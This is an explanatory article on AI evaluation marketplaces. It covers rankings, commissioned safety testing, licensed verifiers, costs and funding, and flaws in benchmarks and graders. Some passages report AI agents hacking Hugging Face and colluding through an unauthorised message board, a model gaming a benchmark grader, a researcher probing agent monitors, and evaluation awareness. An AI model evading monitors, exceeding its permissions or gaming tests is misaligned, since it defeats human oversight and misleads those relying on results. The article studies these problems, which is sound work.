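# Evaluation marketplaces for AI model performance and safety

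## What is an AI evaluation marketplace?

In an AI evaluation marketplace, organisations other than a model's developer (the company that trained it) test the model, and developers, customers, insurers or governments choose the tests, pay for them or rely on the results. The model may power a chatbot, write software or handle customer requests.

"AI evaluation marketplace" is a loose term that covers public rankings of models, the outside testing that AI companies arrange before a release, and schemes in which a government licenses private verifiers. *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate*, an article by Fathom, a US nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, uses "independent oversight marketplace" for a licensing scheme of this kind. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, instead describes a self-sustaining market for evaluations that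 public bodies might help to create. Developers currently have no single exchange where they can have a model tested against agreed criteria and receive a certificate that buyers, insurers and regulators all accept.

### Evaluations, benchmarks, leaderboards and harnesses

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and reports the result. In the simplest kind, a tester gives the model an input and grades the output, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The article gives the example of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) that has to book a flight. The agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the result depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

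Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs certain tasks. Propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way, and safeguard tests check whether users can bypass the protections meant to stop them from getting harmful help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes these three types in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A model that answers virology questions well may be both a better laboratory assistant and a greater hazard, so a capability score cannot settle whether the model is safe to release.

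A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. For example, SWE-bench Verified uses real problem reports from popular software projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the problem without breaking anything that worked before. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three attempts. Its chance of passing is about 98% (1 − 0.25³) if one success is enough, but about 42% (0.75³) if all three attempts must succeed. Anthropic considers the lenient rule suitable for tools where one good answer is enough, and the strict rule suitable for agents that customers need to rely on every time.

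A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by score. One well-known example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer.

The harness is everything around the model during a test, including the prompts, tools, time limits and software. A model with a code editor, the ability to run its code and an hour to work will usually fix more bugs than the same model answering in a single message. Anthropic points out that a test of an agent always measures the model and its harness together.

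The terms "evaluation" and "benchmark" do not have settled meanings. The International Network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks. It notes that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" when it sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026.

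### First-, second- and third-party testing

Most writers on AI sort tests by who carries them out. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, a contractor tests it for the developer. In third-party testing, an outside organisation that the developer does not control tests it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, presents these as points on a spectrum of independence.

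There is a case for outside evaluators even when developers are honest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, argues that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology that is changing this quickly. It says third-party evaluation can draw on thousands of people who are willing to look for risks, who have a wider range of backgrounds, and who have no commercial ties to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, says that few organisations can assess such models rigorously and securely. Both claims can be true, because many people can probe a model once it is on sale, while testing an unreleased model for its potential to assist with biological weapons requires rare expertise, secure handling of information and the developer's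 permission.

Product standards define these parties differently. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control counts as a first party. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product. A hospital that tests a model before buying it is therefore a second party under this definition, though people discussing AI might call it a third party. The phrase "third-party tested" in a model's documentation could have either meaning.

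Outside evaluators paid by the developer are hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum calls them third parties, while *FLARE-AI* would place contracted testing in the second group. It is more useful to classify evaluators by who controls the work than by who pays for it. An evaluator that chooses its methods and reaches its own conclusions remains a third party even if the developer pays it, but one whose work the developer dictates is effectively a contractor. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator free of the developer's control may still be less impartial if it hopes to be hired again.

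*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence more strictly. An independent evaluator must be able to form its own judgements and communicate its findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It must also have the means to run and repeat the tests, and the institutional stability to continue operating. The paper opens with a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, in which Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the records don't show any Kenyan institute running the models. It is unknown whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

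### Why buyers rely on someone else's test

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by using it. With a credence good, the buyer may not know the quality even afterwards. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as goods and services where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. Car repair is the usual example. The driver knows the car runs again, but cannot easily tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough without examining the part the mechanic removed.

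An AI model is partly an experience good. A company soon notices if the model writes clumsy letters, but other qualities stay hidden through years of use. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency. If the model occasionally marks an urgent message as routine, and nobody rereads the routine pile, the staff may think the system works well. Some of the gravest risks never affect the buyer, because the harm would come from a stranger misusing the same model. Ordinary usefulness is therefore generally easier to judge from experience than safety is. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the credence-good idea to benchmark scores, which it describes as stand-ins for capabilities that consumers cannot assess directly.

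An AI developer differs from the textbook mechanic, who knows what is wrong with the car and can exploit the driver's ignorance. The developer knows more than its customers, but it may not know how its own model will behave in a hospital in another country. Even if it disclosed everything it knew, someone would still have to test the model to fill the gaps in its knowledge.

Buyers could in principle evaluate AI models themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, explain that few manage it because evaluations take time and money, and because companies that adopt AI rarely have the information from the developer that a thorough test requires. Markets for other credence goods have often turned to certification. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector*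 (2026) quotes Cathy Wessells, who has written on such markets, as saying that consumers generally trust an independent third party over the producer's own claims. That trust can be misplaced, since a buyer who cannot judge the model usually cannot judge the test either. This is why proposals for evaluation marketplaces often include another body to check the evaluators.

### Three kinds of marketplace

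An imaginary model, Heron, shows how the arrangements differ. Its developer wants to sell it widely, and the hospital group above is thinking of using it to sort patients' messages.

**Public rankings and benchmark publishers.** Soon after Heron's release, a publisher runs it on several benchmarks and lists it fourth. The product is this comparison, which the hospital group, journalists and investors read without paying. According to Dave and colleagues, capital flows towards models with high scores, so fourth place matters a good deal to Heron's developer. Instead of charging readers, some publishers take payment from developers or sell them services, which Dave and colleagues identify as a possible conflict of interest. Research funds may support an academic benchmark. The hospital group can reasonably use the ranking to draw up a shortlist, but it can learn little more from it unless one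 of the benchmarks happens to resemble its own patients' messages.

**Evaluators that developers commission or invite.** Heron's developer has also brought in outside specialists before the release. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several purposes for such work. An assessor may confirm the developer's findings, for example by rerunning a test in which Heron fell just short of a danger threshold. It may use its own methods, including attempts to defeat Heron's safeguards. Or it may supply expertise the developer lacks, for example by designing a test of Heron's knowledge of pathogens. This last role is close to ordinary contracting.

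The developer buys expert labour and, if the evaluator has a good name, some credibility. It is the first to rely on the result, when it decides whether to release the model, while customers and officials rely on whatever becomes public. The developer pays for work it commissions, but an evaluator it invites may draw on other funds. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the developer's side controls the terms in either case. The hospital group may find a page on biological and cyber risks in Heron's release documents. That page is relevant to whether Heron should be on the market, but hardly to whether it can recognise an urgent message.

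**Licensed verifiers.** In Fathom's scheme, a government sets goals for safety and acceptable risk, then authorises private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to work out technical criteria for meeting them. The IVOs compete, and developers can choose whether to seek certification from one. To encourage this, the state might give certified companies some protection against lawsuits. Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested smoke alarms and other consumer products in the twentieth century, as a precedent.

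Suppose a state adopted the goal that AI systems in hospitals must not delay urgent care. Two IVOs might devise different tests for that goal, and Heron's developer would apply to one of them. The developer would be buying a certificate and any legal benefit attached to it. The hospital group, its insurer and perhaps a court would rely on that certificate. Kalkar and colleagues would limit such a finding to one version of Heron in one defined use, so a certificate for sorting messages would not cover drafting discharge letters or a later version of Heron.

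Fathom's article leaves open who would pay. The simplest option is to charge the applicant, but that would bring back the problem of a company paying its own examiner. Kalkar and colleagues discuss a common fund that would stand between the company and the examiner. They also warn that American laws and bills on verification focus largely on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. A scheme modeled on them might certify Heron without ever addressing the hospital group's question.

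Licensed verification is also the least developed of these arrangements. Heron could have a leaderboard rank and a commissioned safety assessment today, but California's law on IVOs, SB 813, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The California State Senate describes the law's framework as voluntary.

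## Who sells AI evaluations, who buys them and who pays?

By mid-2026, sales of AI evaluations were running at well over $100 million a year, although no developer can buy a California certificate yet. Much of the sales money appears to come from AI developers, and it goes to companies that publish rankings. Organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour depend more on donations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

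| Type of evaluator | Examples | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rankings and benchmarks | Arena, Design Arena, Artificial Analysis, Vals AI, Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Private tests and data for developers, subscriptions, venture capital |
| Nonprofit benchmarks | Epoch AI | Grants, with some paid work for developers and governments |
| Open platforms | Hugging Face Community Evals, Kaggle Benchmarks | The wider business of the company that runs the platform |
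| Safety evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Transluce, Apollo Research, Irregular | Donations and grants for the nonprofits; developer contracts and venture capital for the more commercial ones |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxes |

### Ranking and benchmark publishers

Arena's public ranking is free to read. Visitors ask a question, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Since September 2025, Arena has sold developers and other companies a detailed analysis of the votes on their models. By June 2026 this service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In January the company, then called LMArena, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with.

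Arena's $100 million annual revenue figure is a projection of recent sales over twelve months, and the company has not yet earned that much in a year. Customers pay for the testing they use instead of a fixed subscription, so the figure would fall if they bought less testing for a few months. Sacra, an investor-research firm, infers from how fast revenue grew that a few developers and large enterprises supplied most of the early revenue.

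Design Arena, a separate company, applies the same idea to websites, games, images and video. Sacra estimates that Design Arena, with about ten employees, had reached annualized sales of $60 million in July 2026. Users get free access to expensive models, and developers buy the data on their choices. Each request runs on at least four models, so the free service costs Design Arena more as more people use it.

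Artificial Analysis runs models through benchmarks itself and publishes the scores alongside each model's speed and price. In an interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), its founders described two sources of income: large companies subscribe to reports on practical questions, such as whether to lease chips or pay a provider to run a model for them, and AI companies pay for private tests of what they have built. The founders say nobody pays to appear on the public site. Subscriptions start at $3,000 a quarter, according to the company's sales material.

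Vals AI builds benchmarks from the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, and keeps the test questions private. It negotiates each contract separately. According to Sacra, customers pay a subscription plus a fee based on the volume of testing, and Vals publishes free results to win their trust. Co-founder Krishnan (2026) says in *Series A* that revenue has grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, but gives no dollar figure. Scale AI, which publishes the SEAL leaderboards, has a larger business selling human feedback and expert testing to developers.

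Venture capital firms are paying for much of this expansion. Arena has raised $250 million in total, and Vals raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both. These sums reflect what investors hope the companies will earn, so they are weaker evidence of demand than sales.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI's support. Grants provide most of its income. The largest recent grant listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* is $22.7 million, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 95% of the donations whose amounts the page lists. Epoch has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government and the EU's AI Office, among others. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants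 do, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit into its public research.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, let anyone post tests or scores. Neither company needs its evaluation pages to make money, because the pages bring people to a larger business. Google also develops some of the models tested on Kaggle.

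### Safety evaluators and government institutes

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR lists foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

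METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some of the work that donors pay for. Its main item is a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of the study, one researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Everyone who might be harmed by such an operation benefits from this finding, but no single customer has much reason to pay for it, so this kind of work usually needs money from donors or a government.

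METR does accept free use of the companies' models. A theft in March 2026 showed how much that access is worth. An attacker stole one of METR's access keys for publicly available models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage in three weeks. METR (2026) explains that its staff were slow to notice because they were used to enormous volumes of testing and, since the developer had granted the credits for free, had no bill to alert them. An evaluator that paid for its own usage would probably have caught the theft sooner, but it could not have afforded to leave so much credit available.

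SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, and Transluce are also nonprofits. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, has raised venture capital and works for developers. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive people, has been funded by grants and developer contracts. Large consultancies are now entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. NPR notes that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies.

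Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, so neither has to sell its results. Governments also buy evaluation expertise from others. The EU, for example, has contracts with METR and Epoch. Government contracts appeal to small nonprofits because the customer is not also the company being tested.

### What an evaluation costs

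Running a benchmark used to be cheap. The founders of Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that they paid for their first tests themselves and spent a few hundred dollars in total. They had few models to test, and most of the work was asking short questions and checking the answers.

The cost of running a benchmark is roughly the number of models, times the number of tasks, times the number of repeats, times the cost of one attempt. If a publisher runs 50 models on 1,000 tasks, five times each, there are 250,000 attempts. At one cent per attempt, the bill is $2,500. If each attempt is a long agent task that costs a dollar, the bill is $250,000.

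Several of these numbers have grown at once, because developers release more models and agents may take a hundred steps over a task that a chatbot would have answered in one. Repeats are expensive because halving the random error takes about four times as many runs. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until it is 95% confident that a model's overall score is within one point of the true figure, so it spends much more than the single-run cost it publishes. Running a model as good as GPT-4 now costs a hundredth or less of what running GPT-4 did at its launch, but customers mostly want to know about the newest models, which are expensive to run on long tasks.

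The best-documented large bill comes from an incident investigation. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment from OpenAI. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits, which the company provided for free. The credits paid for a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them, at roughly $330 per agent.

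The Next Web links this figure to the objection that independent verification is unaffordable. METR's budget gives the objection some support. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, puts METR's operating budget for 2025 at about $8.2 million, and twenty investigations at this price would have used up nearly all of it. For OpenAI, the price of one investigation is trivial, and the credits probably cost it less than their list price.

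The cost of investigating a multi-day attack is also a poor guide to the price of a routine certificate. To test Heron for sorting patients' messages, an IVO, or licensed verifier, would need realistic messages and clinicians to mark the answers, but it would not need to read the private correspondence of a thousand agents. The clinicians' time might well cost more than the computing.

### Why organisations pay for evaluations

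The hospital group wants a test that helps it choose between Heron and its rivals. Some companies pay for this kind of help. Krishnan says some of the largest corporate users of AI rely on Vals to decide which models to build on, and Artificial Analysis sells its subscriptions mainly to companies making such choices.

Heron's developer has other reasons to pay. Before a launch, it wants to know where users prefer a competitor's answers so that it can improve its own. On launch day it wants publicity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they announce models. Artificial Analysis offers a launch service that includes performance figures, brand assets and "independent validation". The same test can be worth more to a model's seller than to any one potential buyer, because the seller can show a good result to all of them.

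Procurement also creates demand for evaluations. When a large company buys software, its purchasing department often asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes how the supplier protects customers' data. A young supplier pays for the audit because it can lose the sale without one. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), hopes to create the same expectation for AI agents. In Fortune (2025), he compares his company's standard, AIUC-1, to SOC 2 and predicts a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance, a product he had just launched.

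AIUC combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. An auditor tests an AI agent against the standard, AIUC-1, partly by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make the agent fail. Better results can lead to better insurance terms, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The policy covers the company that sells the agent and the customers that use it.

Insurers particularly need test results because AI agents have little or no claims history to base prices on, whereas car insurers have decades of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview about AIUC's plans, describes red-teaming data as a way to price risks without that history. Insurers also have reason to want accurate tests, since they pay the claims if a test misses a serious fault. Existing policies generally don't mention AI, so companies are unsure whether they are covered.

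At least one sizeable company, the AI voice agent maker ElevenLabs, has obtained AIUC-1 certification. It says the certification allowed leading insurers to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Several years of claims would be needed to show whether agents that score well in the audit cause fewer losses. Until then, the discount for a good audit depends on the auditors' judgement.

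No law yet obliges developers to hire outside evaluators, according to NPR, although the leading American AI companies signed a document in 2026 pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. California has until January 2028 to certify the first IVOs under its voluntary framework. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. These laws may make evaluations more valuable to developers that want them.

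### Does a paying market exist?

In May 2025 there were good reasons to doubt that companies could make a business of selling AI evaluations. Liao (2025), in *Why eval startups fail*, observed that every new trend in AI produced companies that hoped to sell evaluations, and that he had seen none succeed outside safety testing. He attributed this mainly to a shortage of customers. A developer who understands what a ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark means can usually run the benchmark without help. A buyer who doesn't understand it has little use for the score and wants a finished product instead. That leaves few customers who know enough to care about an evaluation but not enough to run their own.

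Liao gave two further reasons. People who are good at designing evaluations can earn more and have more influence by helping to train models. He mentioned three researchers who left Epoch AI to found a company that builds training tools. Large developers also put so much effort into raising their scores on public tests that the tests soon lose their value.

Sales figures from that time support him. Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, had annual recurring revenue of $50 million at the end of 2024. Only 2% of it, or about $1 million, came from Weave, its product for testing and evaluating AI applications, according to The Information. Other companies selling evaluation software also had modest revenue, even though investors were keen on them.

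Arena's growth since then contradicts the simplest version of Liao's argument. AI developers are the most expert buyers and run large numbers of their own tests, yet they pay Arena and Design Arena for more, probably because these companies sell something developers cannot easily produce themselves. OpenAI can write a coding test, but it cannot get millions of people to do blind comparisons of its unreleased model with Google's. It also cannot give an independent opinion of its own work.

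But some of this growth fits Liao's wider view that the money is in training models. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply the human judgements that developers use to refine their models. The Next Web reports that Mercor's sales alone have passed $1 billion a year, about ten times Arena's. A developer that buys Arena's analysis to improve its next model is buying something close to training data, which would be useful even if the developer's customers never saw the ranking.

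The evidence is thinner on buyers who are not experts. Liao himself pointed out that Gartner, a market-research firm, makes money by giving executives simple comparisons of technology suppliers. Artificial Analysis now does similar work. It had just over 20 employees at the start of 2026, and its founders described it as fairly sustainable. Vals is also growing quickly. So some companies that use AI will pay for advice about it, but neither firm has said publicly how much of its income comes from them and how much from developers.

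In *2025 is the Year of Evals!*, Dickerson (2025) argues that evaluation becomes a business concern once AI systems take actions instead of only producing text, which is a reason to expect more such customers. An executive may ignore a chatbot's benchmark score but will want to know how often an agent sends a refund to the wrong person. Dickerson co-founded a company that sells evaluation tools, so he has an interest in this being true, and he jokes in the title that people had said the same of 2023 and 2024. His argument is still reasonable, and it also explains why AIUC chose to begin with agents.

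Liao allowed an exception for safety evaluation. METR has grown and has recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, which suggests that a good cause can compete for some of the talent Liao expected to leave. METR's success shows that people value independent safety research, but it does not show that anyone would buy it, because donors made that success possible and METR would turn down the customers best able to pay.

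The commercial market could also shrink quickly. Yupp, another company that ranked models by users' preferences, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Design Arena appears to depend on a few developers for its revenue, which Sacra warns could fall substantially if one or two left.

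## Does a test measure what it claims to measure?

Whether buyers learn what they want to know from an evaluation depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability or risk its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The safety of an AI model can't be observed directly either.

### From a claim to a number

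*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into parts. The designers start with a phenomenon, such as reasoning. They choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, then base a claim on the score. For example, the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that a hospital group may buy, might claim that Heron is safe for medical advice.

The claim that Heron is "safe" could mean that it gets its facts right, spots emergencies, asks for missing information, or doesn't frighten healthy people. These goals can conflict. A model that sends everybody to the emergency department will never miss a heart attack, but no hospital could use it. Unless the developer says which meaning it intends, no test result could prove the claim wrong.

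Next, the developer needs a task. The developer could take one from a medical licensing exam, which comes with agreed answers. But an exam question typically gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and lists the correct answer among the options. A real patient may write that she has felt strange since starting her new tablets, and not mention that she is pregnant. The exam tests how Heron uses the facts it is given, but not whether it would ask for a missing one. In a similar example from mathematics, Bean and colleagues note that the numbers in a calculator-free exam are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger ones.

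A scoring rule that counts every mistake equally can give the same score to a model that makes minor mistakes and one that makes dangerous ones. Suppose Heron and a rival each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, so both score 95%. Heron's 50 mistakes are needless referrals, while its rival's are missed heart attacks.

Even a sensible scoring rule can produce a misleading number if one kind of case far outnumbers the others. If two in every 100 patient messages are urgent, a model that marks every message as routine is right 98% of the time but misses every urgent one. The hospital group needs to know what share of urgent messages Heron catches, which an overall average doesn't measure.

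Finally, someone has to interpret the score, and the interpretation can claim more than the test showed. For example, a model that scores 95% on a licensing exam might be described as "safe for medical advice", with no mention of which patients, which languages or whether a nurse reads the advice first. Bean and colleagues find this problem in the use of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning.

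If a test measures what it claims to, its scores should agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and should not track scores on tests of unrelated abilities too closely. If models' medical scores closely tracked their scores on general trivia, the medical test would probably be measuring general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these two checks, called convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks.

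### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also looked at how often benchmark designers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

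Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% were scored at least partly by exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to the one in the key. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

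The review ends with eight recommendations. The right-hand column below applies them to a test of medical advice.

| Recommendation | For a test of medical advice |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say whether "safe" covers missed emergencies, wrong doses and needless alarm, and score each separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Don't fail good advice because its layout is wrong |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample real messages at random, and try several wordings of the same question |
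| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what old exam questions leave out |
| Prepare for contamination | Hold some questions back, in case the rest enter training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | Give the uncertainty of each score |
| Analyse the errors | Read the failures and work out their causes |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why a high score should predict good advice to patients |

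These counts describe what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may be good even if its paper never discusses validity. The coding was also partly a matter of opinion, as two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it provides no evidence about their quality.

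### Wrong answers and faulty graders

A well-chosen task is little use if the grader marks it wrongly. This is a particular problem with agents, because the grader has to judge a changed booking or an edited program instead of a multiple-choice letter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound result. Task validity requires that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes the agent if and only if the agent has completed the task.

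τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service, shows what can happen otherwise. Some of its airline customers ask for impossible things, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should refuse. The grader also passed an agent that returned an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that never did anything scored 38%, ahead of one built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, which scored 35%.

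They found or collected errors of very different sizes in other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault or loophole | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Tests miss some faulty fixes | Wrong fixes passed on 5.2% of tasks; 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places were wrong |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | Agents can pass without doing the job | A score of 100% is possible with no job done |
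| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Test inputs cover too few cases | Scores 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Poor matching of text answers | Scores 5.2% too high |

The KernelBench fault is easy to reproduce on a small scale. One common function in AI software turns every negative number into zero. If a tester tries only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass.

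Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In WebArena, some agents couldn't finish because the test websites limited how many requests they would accept. An analysis of another test found that strict assumptions about answer format had lowered scores by 5.3%.

Whether an error matters depends on how the score is used. A fault affecting 5.2% of tasks would hardly change a shortlist, but on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where neighbouring scores can be very close, it put about a quarter of the top 50 in the wrong place.

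Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and honest reporting. Among other things, they ask designers to check the answer key, prevent agents from accessing the answers, and supply an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. They also suggest investigating odd results. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven broke the checklist's rules on task validity, seven broke its rules on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests hacking, reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

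Publishers may have fixed some of these faults since mid-2025, but similar ones still turn up. In November 2026, peralice ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a TerminalBench 4.0 task with known loopholes (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The task was to make a program faster, and peralice raised the target so that it would be difficult to reach honestly. The model moved an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. More capable agents are probably better at finding such loopholes, so a grader that worked for last year's models may not work now.

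A program can't grade medical advice by matching it word for word against an answer key. Evaluators can ask clinicians to mark the replies, which is slow, or have another model mark them against a list of points written by experts. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British government's testing, describes using human experts' scores to calibrate such automatic graders. Without this calibration, evaluators can't tell whether the grader rewards good advice or merely confident writing.

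### Elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They can reword the instructions, change the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, train it further on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards, or give it software tools. UK AISI uses all of these methods, but wrote in that early account that it was still far from finding the best performance a determined user might get.

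This makes successes on tests of dangerous capabilities more conclusive than failures. If a tester gets Heron to carry out a cyberattack, Heron can do it, but if the tester fails, either Heron cannot do it or the tester didn't find the way. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester tried hard.

Test results also depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose Heron succeeds at a dangerous step once in every 100 attempts, on average. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures (0.99¹⁰). An attacker who makes 500 has more than a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely gave.

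Safeguards can also distort test results. Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most high-risk hacking requests, and Anthropic then serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outsider who ran a hacking test on the public version would partly be measuring Opus 4.8. That may be a fair test of what an ordinary customer can do, but it could badly understate what someone who stole the underlying model could do with it.

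Good elicitation takes time, and evaluators seldom have much of it. OpenAI and the biology evaluator SecureBio agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to examine a version of OpenAI's Astra model before release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. A voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reassuring result from four days deserves much less weight than the same result from 20.

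If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they later use for the score, the score will be too high. To avoid this, UK AISI keeps separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test.

How much effort to put into elicitation depends on the claim being tested. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the international network's guidance, which ties elicitation to the evaluation's objective. The hospital group needs to know how Heron performs with the instructions its own staff will use, and a score that only a specialist could obtain would mislead it. A government worried about skilled attackers needs the specialist's score. For concerns about beginners, UK AISI suggests using prompts taken from recorded conversations with inexperienced users.

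### Evaluation awareness

The mistakes described so far are the tester's, but a model can also spoil a test by recognising it and changing its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is only partly like a cheating student behaving when the teacher is watching.

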